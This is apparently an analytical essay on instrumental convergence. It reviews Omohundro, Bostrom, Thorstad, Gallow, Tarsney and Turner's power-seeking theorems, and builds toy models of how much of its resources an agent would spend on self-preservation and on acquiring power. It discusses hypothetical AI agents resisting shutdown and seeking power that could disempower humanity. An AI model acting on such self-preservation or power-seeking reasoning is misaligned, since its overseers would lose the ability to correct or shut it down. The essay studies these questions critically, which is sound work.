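# How much of an AI agent's resources self-preservation and other instrumental sub-goals would take

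## Instrumental sub-goals and what it means for them to use resources

An instrumental sub-goal is something an agent pursues only because it helps with something else the agent wants. A final goal is something the agent values for its own sake. An agent here is anything that chooses its actions to bring about some result, whether a person, a company, an animal or a computer program. The distinction between means and ends is ancient and isn't specific to machines. It became important to the study of artificial intelligence in the late 2000s, when a few writers argued that agents with very different final goals would pursue many of the same sub-goals. This thesis is called instrumental convergence. Its two best-known examples are self-preservation, where the agent keeps itself in operation, and resource acquisition, where it gathers resources such as money, energy and computing power.

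If almost any goal gives an AI system some reason to stop people from switching it off and to collect resources that people also need, then a system with a harmless-sounding goal could behave harmfully even if nobody meant it to be dangerous. Many arguments that advanced AI could cause disempowerment, humanity's permanent loss of control over its own future, start from this thesis.

Whether an agent would have these sub-goals is a separate question from how much of its resources it would use on them. An agent with an excellent reason to protect itself can put almost none of its resources into doing so, or most of them.

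### A birthday and a chess robot

A woman buys a train ticket so she can spend her sister's birthday with her in another city. She wants the ticket only for the trip, and wouldn't need it if a friend offered her a lift. Getting the ticket is an instrumental sub-goal that ends with one step of the plan. She also looks both ways before she crosses the road to the station, and she keeps a job that pays for tickets. Both help with the birthday and would help with nearly anything else she might plan. These are persistent sub-goals because they last through all her activity instead of ending with one step.

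We can infer very little about how much of an agent's resources a sub-goal takes from the fact that nearly all agents share it. Nearly everyone who lives near traffic and needs an income looks both ways before crossing the street and has a job. Looking both ways takes a few seconds a day, while the job takes perhaps forty of the week's 168 hours.

Most people also value staying alive for its own sake, so they are an imperfect example of self-preservation as an instrumental sub-goal. The usual AI example is a chess-playing robot from the computer scientist Steve Omohundro. In the version in *Rational agents have universal drives* (Omohundro, 2013), the robot has a utility function, a numerical score that ranks outcomes, and the score goes up only when the robot wins games against good players. Nothing in it rewards existing. But an unplugged robot can't win games, so staying plugged in helps.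 More computing power would help too, and so would money, which could buy chess books and lessons from a tutor. The robot therefore has reasons to preserve itself and acquire resources, although its designer gave it neither goal.

### What Omohundro and Bostrom claimed

*The Basic AI Drives* (Omohundro, 2008) began this literature. By "drives" Omohundro meant "tendencies which will be present unless explicitly counteracted", and he expected them in sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design. He argued that such a system would model its own operation and improve itself, make its goals explicit as a utility function, and try to behave like the rational agent of economic theory. It would also protect its utility function from alteration, its way of measuring success from corruption, and itself from harm. Finally, it would acquire resources and use them efficiently.

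Each of these covers many activities. In the 2013 piece, self-protection includes hardening the machine physically, storing data redundantly and in several places, guarding against intruders, detecting deception and copying the whole system. Omohundro (2009), in *AGI-08 Talk*, a conference talk given in March 2008, lists the basic resources as space, time, free energy and matter. Having more of them helps with almost any goal. Omohundro (2016), in *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence*, later summed up the case for self-protection: if your goal is to play good chess, and you can't play when you are off, you should try not to let anyone turn you off. He allowed for exceptions, such as a system whose goal is to turn itself off, but thought them irrelevant to most real systems.

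Omohundro describes these drives as strong, but he also says that at least one of them depends on how many resources it would take. In the 2008 talk he predicted that the robot would "act strongly" to prevent its own destruction, and that a system facing barriers to self-improvement would devote all its efforts to getting round them. In the same talk, he said that a self-improving system will want to remove every irrationality in itself "if it is not too expensive in terms of resources". The 2013 piece makes a similar comparison for efficiency, in which the system spends resources once to find a better algorithm and then benefits for the rest of its life. Omohundro therefore outlines the trade-off between resources and benefits, but in neither text does he give a figure for what any drive would take.

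Nick Bostrom, a philosopher then at Oxford, gave the thesis its standard form in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012). He argued that certain sub-goals would raise an agent's chance of achieving its goal across a wide range of final goals and situations, so many intelligent agents would probably pursue them. He discussed self-preservation, keeping one's final goals unchanged, cognitive enhancement, better technology and resource acquisition.

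Bostrom argued that if an agent's final goal extends some way into the future, the agent can often make success more likely by being around then, so it has a reason now to try to survive. He concluded that even agents that place no final value on their own survival would, "under a fairly wide range of conditions", care about it instrumentally "to some degree". Readers who remember the thesis tend to forget the second qualification, which concerns how strongly such agents would care. He also doubted that a software agent need care much about any particular body or running copy of itself, since it could switch bodies or make exact duplicates. Something must go on pursuing the goal, but a duplicate elsewhere might be enough.

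Bostrom concluded that an extremely wide range of final goals would lead a superintelligence with no rivals to acquire resources without limit. He called it entirely unwarranted to suppose that such an agent would want only enough to run its own mind comfortably. With mature technology, it could use matter and energy for almost any purpose, including more computation, backup systems and perimeter defences, and these projects could use up more than a planet's worth of material. Getting more resources would also become easier. Once the agent had built and launched one self-reproducing space probe, its copies would do the rest of the collecting, so expansion could be worthwhile even if the extra resources were only marginally useful. In Bostrom's account, agents that lack this technology, or have competitors of similar power, may often find it not worth investing anything in acquiring more.

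In Bostrom's probe scenario, the agent ends up with an enormous quantity of resources because acquiring each addition uses very little of what it already has. His conclusion is about how much the agent would gather. The share of its existing resources that it would use up to do so is a separate quantity, and in this scenario it is tiny.

Bostrom disliked the word "drive" because it suggests an urge like hunger. He observed in a footnote that we wouldn't normally say people have a drive to fill out their tax returns, even though doing so is a fairly convergent sub-goal in modern societies, since it averts trouble that would get in the way of most other plans. The example also shows that a sub-goal can be widely shared without taking much time. A great many people with little else in common file their taxes every year, and most of them finish within a few days.

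### From having a reason to spending

A reason to pursue something does not determine how much of its resources an agent will use on it. The philosopher David Thorstad makes a closely related point in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026). He finds a hidden inference in Bostrom's formulation, from the claim that certain things would help agents achieve a wide range of goals to the claim that a wide range of agents would probably pursue those things. Agents usually have several goals at once, so they may not pursue something just because it would help with some of them. Thorstad gives the example of money, which would serve many of his goals. He very much hopes for his monthly pay, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values other people's welfare, fairness and the rule of law.

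Even the second claim leaves open how far agents would pursue power. Thorstad holds that the argument that AI endangers humanity needs a still stronger claim, that agents would pursue power to a degree that would permanently disempower people if they succeeded. His "degree" measures how much power an agent seeks, which differs from the fraction of its resources it uses to seek it. A very capable agent might gain a great deal of power using few of its resources, while a weak one might use everything it has and gain none.

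The same gap exists for self-preservation. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, points out that survival may help with one of an agent's goals and hinder another, such as respect for what people want. To predict what the agent will do, one has to know all of its final goals and how much weight each carries. The chess robot example leaves out this difficulty because the robot has only one goal, so anything that helps with that goal and has no downside is worth doing. An agent with several goals also has to consider the harm a sub-goal does to its other goals.

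Even an agent with a single goal may spend little on protecting itself when the stakes are high, although Omohundro's phrase "act strongly" can suggest otherwise. The robot loses every future game if someone unplugs it, so its score depends on staying plugged in. But if a lock on the power socket costs one unit of money and removes the danger completely, the robot buys the lock and goes back to chess. Similarly, the members of a household with running water would die without drinking water, yet what they drink costs them very little. The stakes determine the most an agent would be willing to spend on protection, while the amount it actually spends depends on the price of protection and how well it works.

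*An Aristotelian Ontology of Instrumental Goals* (Fourie, 2025) reviews work since 2012 and finds that most of it concerns how instrumental goals emerge, what amplifies them and how designers might mitigate them. Fourie's own proposal uses Aristotle's idea of hypothetical necessity. If a designer gives a system an end, and the system pursues it over a long period in a particular environment, then certain enabling conditions become necessary for that end. This seems a fair description of why a chess robot needs electricity, but it leaves open how much the robot would use.

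The gap matters more because low resource use can support opposite conclusions. If guarding against shutdown takes almost no resources, then agents with almost any goal will do it, which a person worried about AI can count as a reason for concern. A person who is not worried can take the same fact to mean that the agent will do hardly anything about shutdown.

### Measuring what a sub-goal takes

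To settle disputes of this kind one needs to say which quantity is in dispute, and for that one needs a unit. Real agents draw on many sorts of resource. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) singles out money, energy and computing power as all-purpose resources, which make an agent more effective at whatever ends it sets itself. Since an agent can often exchange one of these for another, it is a tolerable simplification to count everything in units of computing. (The simplification breaks down where no exchange is possible. An agent with plenty of computing and one hour before its deadline cannot buy a second hour.)

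In an example with made-up figures, another chess-playing agent has 1,000 units of computing. It uses 20 on backups and security and 200 on extra hardware, which later yields 300 units. Nothing goes wrong in the meantime, nobody tries to stop the agent, and it values a unit later as much as a unit now.

| | Units spent | Units returned | Gross share of the 1,000 | Net cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
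| Backups and security | 20 | 0 | 2% | 20 |
| Extra hardware | 200 | 300 | 20% | −100 |
| Both together | 220 | 300 | 22% | −80 |

Three descriptions of this agent's use of resources are all correct. It puts 22 percent of its resources into instrumental sub-goals, and it puts 2 percent into self-preservation. Its sub-goals also give it a net gain, because the hardware eventually leaves it with 1,080 units for chess, compared with the 1,000 it would have had if it had ignored both sub-goals.

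The first and last of these statements differ because one uses gross spending and the other uses net cost. Gross spending counts everything that goes into a sub-goal. Net cost is what the sub-goal uses up minus what it brings back, so it is negative when the sub-goal brings back more than it uses. Both figures are valid. Gross spending shows what the agent is doing with its resources at the time, which is what an observer would see, and until the hardware yields its return, only 780 units are free for chess. Net cost shows whether the final goal ends up with more or fewer resources. The first row has a zero because a backup returns no computing. Its value lies in preventing losses, which this ledger leaves out. Counting the expected loss avoided as a return would lower the net cost of self-preservation, possibly below zero.

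As an agent's total resources grow, the share that goes to a sub-goal can stay the same while the absolute amount rises, or the amount can stay the same while the share falls. Suppose an agent with 1,000 units uses 2 percent of them, or 20 units, for self-preservation. If an agent with a million units uses the same share, that is 20,000 units, twenty times everything the smaller agent owned. But if 20 units provide all the security an agent can get, the larger agent also uses 20, which is only 0.002 percent of its total. The amount usually matters more to people who have to live alongside the agent or who want the same electricity. The share is a better measure of what the agent spends its time on.

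Both of these describe past spending. What the agent does next depends on the value of the next unit, which economists call its marginal value and which can be very different from the average. Suppose the first 100 units of hardware returned 180 and the second 100 returned 120, which together make the 300 in the table. A third 100 would return only 90. An agent that looked at averages would see 300 units spent and 390 returned, and would buy the third batch. It would end up 10 units worse off than if it had stopped at two. Omohundro's rule for dividing resources relies on marginal value: the agent should shift resources until the next unit would do equal good wherever it was used. A small share is therefore poor evidence that an agent cares little about a sub-goal. Self-preservation might take 2 percent because the agent would gain almost nothing from further security, or because further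 security would be valuable but isn't available to buy.

The share of resources that self-preservation takes also depends on how often the agent must act to protect itself. Suppose an agent receives 1,000 units in each of ten periods. If it uses 20 on security once, at the start, self-preservation takes 0.2 percent of its lifetime resources. If it must use 20 in every period, self-preservation takes 2 percent. The sub-goal of staying in operation persists in both cases, but the resource use persists only in the second. An observer who looked only at the first period would see the agent use 20 units in both cases.

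How long a sub-goal stays useful depends on the agent's horizon, which is how far into the future its goal gives it reason to plan. The computer scientist Stuart Russell pointed out that a robot can't fetch the coffee if it is dead. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) adds that survival helps such a robot only until it has fetched the coffee, whereas an agent with a broad final goal would have sub-goals on far larger scales and over far longer times. The horizon can also determine whether sub-goals use up resources or add to them overall. If the chess tournament ends before the new hardware has returned anything, the 200 units are lost, and the two sub-goals together use 220 units instead of producing a net gain of 80.

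Even with all this specified, the count depends partly on a choice, because one item can serve both the task and the agent's survival. Suppose that 12 of the 20 units in the first row go to a nightly copy of the agent's files. The copy protects its analysis of chess openings, which it would otherwise have to redo after a disk failure. That would be useful to any chess program, whether or not it had a future to protect. The same copy also lets someone restart the agent after a crash. If all 12 units count as self-preservation, the total for self-preservation is the full 20 units, or 2 percent. If only what the agent uses beyond the needs of the task counts, the total is 8 units, or 0.8 percent. The literature has the same ambiguity. Omohundro's list includes redundant storage as a form of self-protection, while Bostrom's paper mentions backup systems as one of the things an agent might do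 with resources it has acquired. The agent's behaviour and total resource use are the same under either method, so estimates of 0.8 and 2 percent may differ only in how they classify the copy.

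## Why a useful sub-goal may not be worth its price

Whether an agent pursues something useful depends on what the agent must give up to get it. Thorstad builds much of his criticism of the argument from power-seeking on this point. He separates three claims of increasing strength. Goal Realization is the claim that things such as power would help with a wide range of goals. Goal Pursuit is the claim that a wide range of agents would probably pursue these things. Catastrophic Goal Pursuit is the claim that agents would probably pursue them far enough to disempower humanity if they succeeded.

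Thorstad's bank-robbery example shows why evidence for a weaker claim doesn't carry over to a stronger one. His salary and the contents of a bank vault would serve the same goals, but because of his scruples he is willing to pursue only the salary. He is even less willing to seek control over all of humanity. He thinks most people are like this, not only because they expect to fail but also because they find the prospect of ruling the world unappealing. As the prize grows from a salary to a vault's contents to global control, so does the sacrifice, which must be weighed against the prize's usefulness.

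In Thorstad's view, anyone who argues for Catastrophic Goal Pursuit must therefore show both that power would be very useful to AI systems and that the systems would care so little about the consequences that they would be willing to disempower humanity to gain it.

### What counts as a price

In the robbery case, the robbery would damage other things Thorstad values. But even an agent with no scruples can have reason not to pursue a useful sub-goal. In *Instrumental Divergence*, the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow observes that being a billionaire might help him pursue his ends, but he isn't at all likely to try to become one because he values the time it would take more than the wealth. He would also probably fail. For Gallow, whether a pursuit is rational depends on its benefits and drawbacks, the chance of success, the consequences of failure and what else the agent could be doing.

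Whether an agent seeks more money can depend on how much time and effort getting it would take. Levinstein and Rushing (2023), in *Robustness and Resource Control*, imagine a great mathematician who wants to spend her time proving theorems. She needs some money for food and shelter, and she would cross the street for an extra $10 million. She might still refuse to spend a large part of her life getting rich, because that would leave her less time for mathematics.

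Levinstein and Rushing distinguish controlling resources that matter to people from being well placed to reach one's own goal whatever happens. They expect capable agents to seek the second, but whether that requires seizing resources depends on the agent's goal and abilities. An AI that calculates digits of pi, for example, might do better to ensure that a healthy economy produces chips than to capture the chip factories. They personally estimate a 25 percent chance that an advanced AI would pursue power in a way that threatens humanity's existence.

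People sometimes reply that a superintelligent agent could acquire resources and technology so easily that it would lose almost nothing by doing so. Gallow answers that something counts as a loss only if the agent doesn't want it, so anyone who assumes the losses are small is assuming something about the agent's desires, which the argument was supposed to leave open. This seems only partly right. Desires do determine whether robbing a bank counts as a loss. But if an agent can earn $10 million in ten minutes instead of ten years, it gives up less of whatever it would otherwise have done with the time, and that holds for nearly any desire. Greater ability reduces the time and effort an agent needs, but it may not reduce the damage to the agent's other values. Even a short delay can be too much for some goals. Gallow describes an agent that wants only to bring someone a quart of milk as soon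 as possible, and stopping to hoard resources would only delay the delivery.

### A theorem about keeping options open

Several researchers have tried to prove a version of instrumental convergence mathematically. Most of their results build on one by Turner, Smith and colleagues (2021) in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, though an earlier theorem about agents that can easily gather resources does not. Turner, Smith and colleagues model the agent's situation as a Markov decision process, which has a set of states, actions that move the agent between them, and a reward function that gives each state a number. An optimal agent collects as much reward as possible. A discount rate between 0 and 1 sets how much later rewards count, and the higher the rate, the more they count.

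A small decision tree illustrates the main idea. At a fork, the left path leads to outcome A, and the right path leads to a second fork, where the agent can choose outcome B, C or D. Both routes take equally long, and the agent stays permanently in the outcome it reaches. Suppose the four outcomes carry rewards of 1, 2, 3 and 4, but we don't know which outcome has which reward. There are 24 ways to assign the rewards. The agent should go left in the six where A has the reward of 4, and right in the other 18.

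The general proof works by swapping rewards. If an assignment makes left better, exchanging A's reward with B's makes right better. Each assignment that favours left is therefore matched by a different one that favours right, so those favouring left never outnumber those favouring right. Turner and colleagues prove this for any process in which the larger branch contains a copy of the smaller one, meaning that relabelling states can turn the smaller branch into part of the larger (with some conditions on how the branches connect). They compare the rearrangements of a reward function to voters. In their paper, "most reward functions" means that, whatever reward function one starts with, the branch with more options gets at least as many votes as the other.

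In the model, shutdown is a state the agent cannot leave. In Pac-Man, for example, a player who dies is stuck in the "game over" state, while a player who stays alive can still end up in thousands of others. So for an agent that maximises its long-run average reward, staying alive is better under most reward functions, including ones unrelated to the game's score. Turner and colleagues also conjecture, but do not prove, that optimal agents that give the distant future nearly full weight tend to accumulate resources at the expense of others.

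Thorstad doubts that we can learn much about any actual agent by counting rearranged reward functions. He values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. We can swap those numbers on paper, but it doesn't follow that he might easily have grown up preferring to rob her. He also argues that the same counting method can favour a harmless outcome. Suppose designers give an agent access to Dreamland, a large network of states where it can move freely and do no harm, but which it can never leave. If Dreamland is big enough, it offers more options than the world outside, so most reward functions favour going in. Perhaps agents really would go in, which would give designers an easy fix for the danger. But a sophisticated agent might treat all those similar states as roughly one, and then counting states is a poor guide to what it will do.

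Turner and colleagues partly anticipate this, noting that some rearrangements are more likely than others in practice because designers usually try to specify a good reward function. Turner and Tadepalli (2022) later extended the approach to a wider range of decision-makers, including ones that choose at random or learn from their environment, because training may not produce agents that are even approximately optimal.

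These disputes are about which goals agents will have. But even for an agent whose goals really are random, the theorem ranks the two branches without measuring how much better one is than the other. Suppose one agent's four rewards are 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6, and another's are 1, 0, 0 and 0, each in an unknown order. Going right is better for each agent in three quarters of the orderings. Now subtract a penalty of 0.25 for going right. The agent with a single good outcome still goes right in three quarters of the orderings, because it gains a full unit whenever the 1 isn't on A. The agent that likes all four outcomes has less to gain, so it goes right only when A is its worst outcome, which is a quarter of the time. Without the penalty, both agents go right equally often, so we can't use that count to predict which would still go right with it. The model also has no natural place for a fixed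 penalty. It can represent one only as a low reward in some state, and rearranging the rewards moves the low ones along with the high ones.

Even the ranking can fail if one replaces "more options" with "more power". Turner and colleagues define a position's power, roughly, as the best the agent could do from there, averaged over possible reward functions. If rewards are spread evenly between 0 and 1, a dead end has power 1/2, and a free choice between two lasting outcomes has power 2/3. Turner's thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), gives an example in which one action leads to a position with power 3/4 and another to a position with power 2/3, yet the first is optimal with a probability of only one third. A position can have a higher average because it is far better under a minority of reward functions, even though going elsewhere is slightly better under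 most of them.

### A toll on the larger branch

Calculating how often an agent would give something up for extra options requires a specific assumption about its goals. Christian Tarsney's *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* leaves such calculations to future research, but mentions that they could be done by assuming that each outcome's value is independent of the others and equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. The following illustration applies that assumption to the tree above.

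The agent knows all four rewards before it chooses. Going right costs a toll c, in the same units as the rewards. Call the best of the three rewards on the right M and the single reward on the left Y. The agent should go right when M − c is greater than Y. If M is above c, the chance that Y falls below M − c is simply M − c, and the probability density of M is 3M². Averaging over all values of M from c to 1 gives

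P(right is better) = ∫ (M − c) · 3M² dM = 3/4 − c + c⁴/4.

With n outcomes on the right instead of three, the same steps give n/(n+1) − c + cⁿ⁺¹/(n+1).

| Toll | 3 outcomes on the right | 10 outcomes | 1,000 outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 75% | 91% | nearly 100% |
| 0.25 | 50% | 66% | 75% |
| 0.5 | 27% | 41% | 50% |
| 0.75 | 8% | 16% | 25% |

With no toll, three quarters of such agents go right, as in the count of 24 assignments. With a toll of 0.25, a quarter of the largest possible reward, about half go right. This is roughly because the best of three draws averages 0.75 and a single draw averages 0.5, so the extra options are worth 0.25 to a typical agent. With a toll of 0.5, nearly three quarters of agents go left.

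Adding outcomes to the right branch makes an agent more likely to accept the toll c, but the probability can never exceed 1 − c because no outcome can be worth more than 1. An agent with a thousand outcomes on the right branch and one on the left is as likely to refuse a toll of 0.5 as to accept it. The exact percentages depend on the uniform distribution, and agents that each care about one rare outcome would respond to tolls quite differently.

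### What random desires favour

Gallow also supposes that an agent's desires are random, but he lets the agent care about more things. He imagines a superintelligent agent called Sia and gives each way the world might turn out a number for how much Sia wants it. He assumes that every world has the same expected number, that numbers above and below the average are equally likely, and that each world's number is independent of the rest. A world includes the choices Sia made, so Sia can care about its own choices as well as their results. An agent that wants to calculate pi, for example, may object to taking time off to disempower humanity, whatever it would gain by doing so.

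Under these assumptions, Sia is equally likely to choose either act in a single decision between two, no matter how much one looks like a grab for power. Biases appear when Sia has three or more acts to choose from or makes several decisions in a row.

Sia is biased towards acts that leave less to chance. If an act could lead to many different worlds, its expected value is an average over them and is seldom very high or very low. An act with only one possible result can be excellent or terrible, and Sia chooses it when it is excellent. The effect is modest. In Gallow's example with three acts, Sia's probabilities of choosing each are about 38, 33 and 29 percent. Sia is also more likely than not to keep its present desires in many simple decisions, since a future self with different desires might choose something the present Sia likes less.

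The remaining bias Gallow finds is towards acts that allow more choices later. Suppose that each day Sia can take that day's prize, which ends the game, or wait for the next day's. Only one plan takes the first prize and all the others begin with waiting, so if her desires are random, she is much more likely to wait on the first day. The same reasoning applies to the tree with no toll, where one plan leads to A and three go right. Gallow agrees with Turner and colleagues on this point.

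Gallow thinks these biases give at best weak support to the view that catastrophe is the default outcome. He notes that a person who picks a number between one and a billion is more likely to pick 500,000,000 than 456,034, but is very unlikely to pick either. He also proves that in a single decision with three acts, Sia has at least a 25 percent chance of choosing any given one, so random desires never come close to ruling an act out. Because costs are part of Sia's unknown desires, the bias towards later choices holds only with all else equal. It doesn't determine how much time, for example, Sia would spend to gain an extra choice.

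Gallow finds no general bias towards survival. Suppose Sia can take a safe option, which keeps it alive and ends the sequence of decisions, or play Russian roulette with a one-in-six chance of destruction. If it plays and survives, it faces the same decision again. Playing can lead to many more choices, so random desires favour playing. The case is contrived, because staying alive usually leaves an agent with more to decide, but it shows that favouring later choices is different from favouring survival. He concludes that the instrumental convergence thesis contains some truth but is mostly false, and that we need empirical work on what desires, if any, future AI systems are likely to have.

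### When power predicts what an agent does

Tarsney is more sympathetic to convergence. He measures power by the range of lotteries an agent can bring about, where a lottery is a set of possible outcomes with a probability for each. If one position offers every lottery that another does and more, an agent with random goals is more likely to choose it. If the extra lotteries would let the agent do a little better whatever its goals were, the agent is practically certain to choose it. Survival nearly always meets at least the first condition, because a surviving agent could do nothing and so, with some idealisation, still bring about whatever would have happened without it.

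Gallow had warned that if we define power as involving no sacrifice, it becomes trivially true that power is worth having. Tarsney responds that his results also imply some willingness to make sacrifices for power. An agent that strictly prefers the more powerful position will accept a small enough risk to reach it. The largest risk it will accept depends on how much its present position is worth to it. Suppose, with made-up values, that the more powerful position is worth 0.8 to an agent, its present position is worth 0.7, and a failed attempt leaves it with 0. The agent should make the attempt only if the chance of failure is below 12.5 percent. If its present position is worth 0.2 instead, that threshold rises to 75 percent.

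Most real choices open some possibilities and close others, so it may be unclear which option gives more power. Tarsney proves that a better definition of power can't fix this, because we can't use any complete ranking of positions by power to predict which one an agent with unknown goals is more likely to choose. His proof compares two positions in a case with ten possible outcomes. The first lets the agent rule out any one outcome, leaving the other nine equally likely, at about 11 percent each. The second lets it raise any one outcome's probability to 25 percent, leaving about 8 percent for each of the others. An agent that dreads one outcome and likes the other nine equally will choose the first position. An agent that wants one outcome and cares nothing for the rest will choose the second. We therefore need to know something about the agent's goals to predict its choice.

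Near-total power is a special case because it includes both the veto and the boost. Whatever its goals, an agent that could bring about any outcome with certainty would gain nothing from being in any other position, and being able to bring about nearly any outcome with near certainty is nearly as good. Tarsney concludes that most agents who maximise expected utility would find such power tempting if they had a good chance of getting it, and that they might accept large sacrifices or risks to do so. He makes an exception for agents that already expect to do very well or would have to give up a great deal. This exception could cover many cases. In the toll example, the branch with a thousand outcomes almost always contains something close to the agent's ideal, yet half of the agents still avoid it when the toll is 0.5.

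He also describes a world, like the one people live in now, in which no agent can hope for anything like total power. Seeking power there usually carries great risks and rules out things like a quiet private life, so we may learn little about what AI agents would do from the fact that power is useful for most goals.

### When a high price is worth paying

The best reply to Thorstad accepts that gaining power carries a toll but disputes that the toll would deter many capable agents. A toll of 0.5 is high in the example because the agent gets only one reward, of at most 1, in return. Suppose instead that the agent collects its outcome's reward in each of 100 periods and incurs the toll once. A toll of 5 is then five times the best reward available in any period, but it averages only 0.05 per period, and 70 percent of agents would accept it. Higher stakes have the same effect as a longer horizon.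 If the agent collects only one reward, but rewards range from 0 to 100, a toll of 5 is again a twentieth of the maximum.

Turner and colleagues point out that in the extreme case of their model, a discount rate of 1, an optimal agent ignores rewards it receives only in passing, because only the long-run average counts. No finite one-time loss can then outweigh even a slight lasting improvement. The size of the loss matters again once the agent gives the future a little less weight. An improvement of 0.01 per period is worth 1 in total at a discount rate of 0.99 and 10 at a rate of 0.999, so an agent should accept a one-time loss of 5 to get it at the higher rate but not at the lower one. Together with Tarsney's point about near-total power, this gives a defender of Catastrophic Goal Pursuit an argument that the theorem alone doesn't supply, which is that a patient agent with a great deal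 to gain could rationally sacrifice a lot for a position it would keep.

The reply is much weaker for losses that recur. If agents incur the penalty of 0.5 in every period, perhaps because they must keep defending what they took, only 27 percent go right, however long the horizon. Damage to other things the agent values can recur in the same way. Disempowerment is permanent by definition, so for an agent that gives real weight to people's control over their own future, a longer horizon multiplies the loss as well as the gain.

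Much then depends on how much weight the agent gives to people. Thorstad describes two kinds of dangerous agent. One treats human disempowerment as far less bad than it should. The other may weigh disempowerment properly, but values some other goal so strongly that achievable amounts of that goal outweigh it. He argues that ordinary flaws in training needn't produce either kind. A system that slightly overvalues people drinking green tea is misaligned in a sense, but it is far from willing to sacrifice humanity's future for that goal.

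Thorstad reports a conversation with OpenAI's language model GPT-4o as evidence that AI systems can recognise such trade-offs. He gave it the sole aim of curing cancer as quickly as possible and asked whether it would infect all living humans with tumours to speed up the research. It refused and gave moral reasons. This is thin evidence, because what a system says it would do may not match what it does given the opportunity. In an earlier version of his argument, *What power-seeking theorems do not show* (2024), Thorstad distinguishes understanding morality from being motivated by it. He allows that superintelligent agents might lack the motivation, but he thinks people who believe this need to argue for it.

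Tarsney remarks that a 50/50 chance that the first superintelligent agent has power-seeking tendencies would be more than enough reason to worry. But he thinks it would be most interesting to know how likely such an agent is to seek power when its chance of success is limited and failure would be very bad for it. Calculating that would require well-motivated assumptions about the agent's likely goals and about the drawbacks and risks of seeking power over humanity.

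## How much an agent would spend on staying in operation

The resources an agent would use on self-preservation are easier to estimate than those it would use on power over humanity, because an agent either stays in operation or doesn't, and whatever it uses on protection can't go toward its goal. The year before *The Basic AI Drives*, Omohundro (2007) argued in *The nature of self-improving artificial intelligence* that self-improvement leads systems to divide their physical and computational resources according to "a universal principle". Applied to survival, the principle determines when an agent stops putting more resources into protection, though that point differs greatly from one agent to another.

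### The resource balance principle

In *Stanford Computer Systems Colloquium Talk*, Omohundro (2007) derived the principle from a small programming problem. Two programs share a fixed amount of space, and the aim is to run both as quickly as possible. A program with more space is usually faster because it can store answers instead of recomputing them, but each addition of space tends to save less time than the one before. If one more unit of space would speed up the first program more than the second, the system should move space from the second to the first until both would gain equally from another unit. Omohundro compares this to a piston between two gases, which moves until the pressures are equal.

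He then extends the argument to any resource and any set of uses. If slightly larger lungs would do more for an animal than a slightly larger heart, the animal would be better off with larger lungs and a smaller heart. A company can divide its budget between departments in the same way. Omohundro calls the general rule the resource balance principle: resources should move between uses until the last unit adds equally to expected utility everywhere. (Expected utility is the value of the possible outcomes to the agent, averaged according to how probable they are.)

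An agent can use some of its resources to protect itself. Each additional unit it uses this way is worth the reduction in its chance of being shut down or destroyed, multiplied by what it would lose if that happened. The agent should use the unit for protection only if it would do less good in the task. How much it devotes to protection therefore depends on how serious the threat is, how many resources protection takes and how much survival is worth.

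This is hard to reconcile with another passage in the same lecture, where Omohundro says that being turned off is "about the worst thing that can happen" to such a system, and that it will do anything it can to prevent it. An agent that followed his own principle wouldn't do everything it could. A chess robot that put all its resources into protection would have none left for chess, and the hundredth protective measure may reduce the risk too little to justify the resources it takes.

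The principle assumes that the agent can move resources in small units and that each use has diminishing returns. It doesn't apply directly to the lock on the power socket, because half a lock is useless, so the agent has to compare having the lock with not having it. The agent may also put no resources into a use if even the first unit would do more good elsewhere.

### A model with one budget and one threat

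The following model is an illustration and comes from no source. An agent has a budget R and spends x of it on protection. The threat has a fixed size h, and the agent survives with probability x/(x + h), so h is the amount of protection that gives it an even chance. If it survives, it turns the remaining R − x units into output, one for one. If it doesn't, it produces nothing. Its expected output is

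x(R − x)/(x + h).

Setting the derivative to zero gives x² + 2hx − hR = 0, and the positive solution is

x = √(h² + hR) − h.

With a budget of 100 and a threat of 1, an agent that spends one unit on protection has an even chance of surviving and an expected output of 49.5. If it spends 50, it survives 98 percent of the time but has only 50 units left for its goal, so its expected output is 49. It does much better by spending 9, which gives it a 90 percent chance of surviving and an expected output of 81.9. Spending 10 would raise the chance of survival to 90.9 percent. That would add about 0.8 to expected output, but having one less unit for the goal would subtract about 0.9.

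| Budget | Threat | Best spending on protection | Share of budget | Chance of survival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 9.0 | 9% | 90% |
| 100 | 4 | 16.4 | 16% | 80% |
| 100 | 100 | 41.4 | 41% | 29% |
| 10,000 | 1 | 99.0 | 1% | 99% |

The agent with 10,000 units spends about eleven times as many units on protection as the agent with 100, but the share of its resources that it spends is only a ninth as large. It has more to lose, so it protects itself more and is safer.

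Quadrupling the threat less than doubles the spending. If each unit of protection takes twice as many resources, the effect is the same as doubling the threat: h doubles, because the agent needs to spend twice as much for an even chance of staying in operation. When the threat is as large as the whole budget, the agent spends 41 percent of its budget and still probably fails.

In this model, the budget is both what the agent can spend and what it stands to lose. For an agent with a long horizon, these two amounts can be very different. Suppose it has 100 units now and will receive another 9,900 later, but only if it survives a threat of size 1 today. Its stake is 10,000, so the best amount to spend is again 99 units. This time, that is 99 percent of what it has now but only 1 percent of what it will receive if it survives.

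### Which results depend on the survival curve

The formula x/(x + h) is convenient, but nobody has measured how an AI agent's chance of survival rises with its spending. Only some of the results hold for a wide range of curves.

If protection uses up resources the goal needs, the agent keeps part of its budget for the goal on any curve, because spending the whole budget on protection would leave it nothing to produce with. It can still reach maximum safety if that takes less than the whole budget.

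The agent would also spend at most half its budget on protection if each unit of protection adds no more to the chance of survival than the unit before it. Say the agent spends x of its budget R on protection and survives with probability P. The last unit of protection then adds at most the average, P/x, to the chance of survival. At the best level of spending, that added chance multiplied by the remaining output, R − x, equals the expected output the agent gives up by buying the last unit. The agent gives up one unit of output, which it would have had only if it survived, so the expected loss is P. P is therefore at most (P/x)(R − x), which means x is at most R − x, and so at most half of R.

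The ceiling no longer holds if protection is useless below some threshold. If 59 units achieve nothing and 60 remove the danger completely, an agent with 100 units should spend 60. The ceiling also doesn't hold if output has diminishing returns, because the agent then loses less by taking units away from its task. Where the ceiling does hold, it applies to the whole stake, including units the agent expects later, so the agent that expected 9,900 more units could spend nearly all of its present 100.

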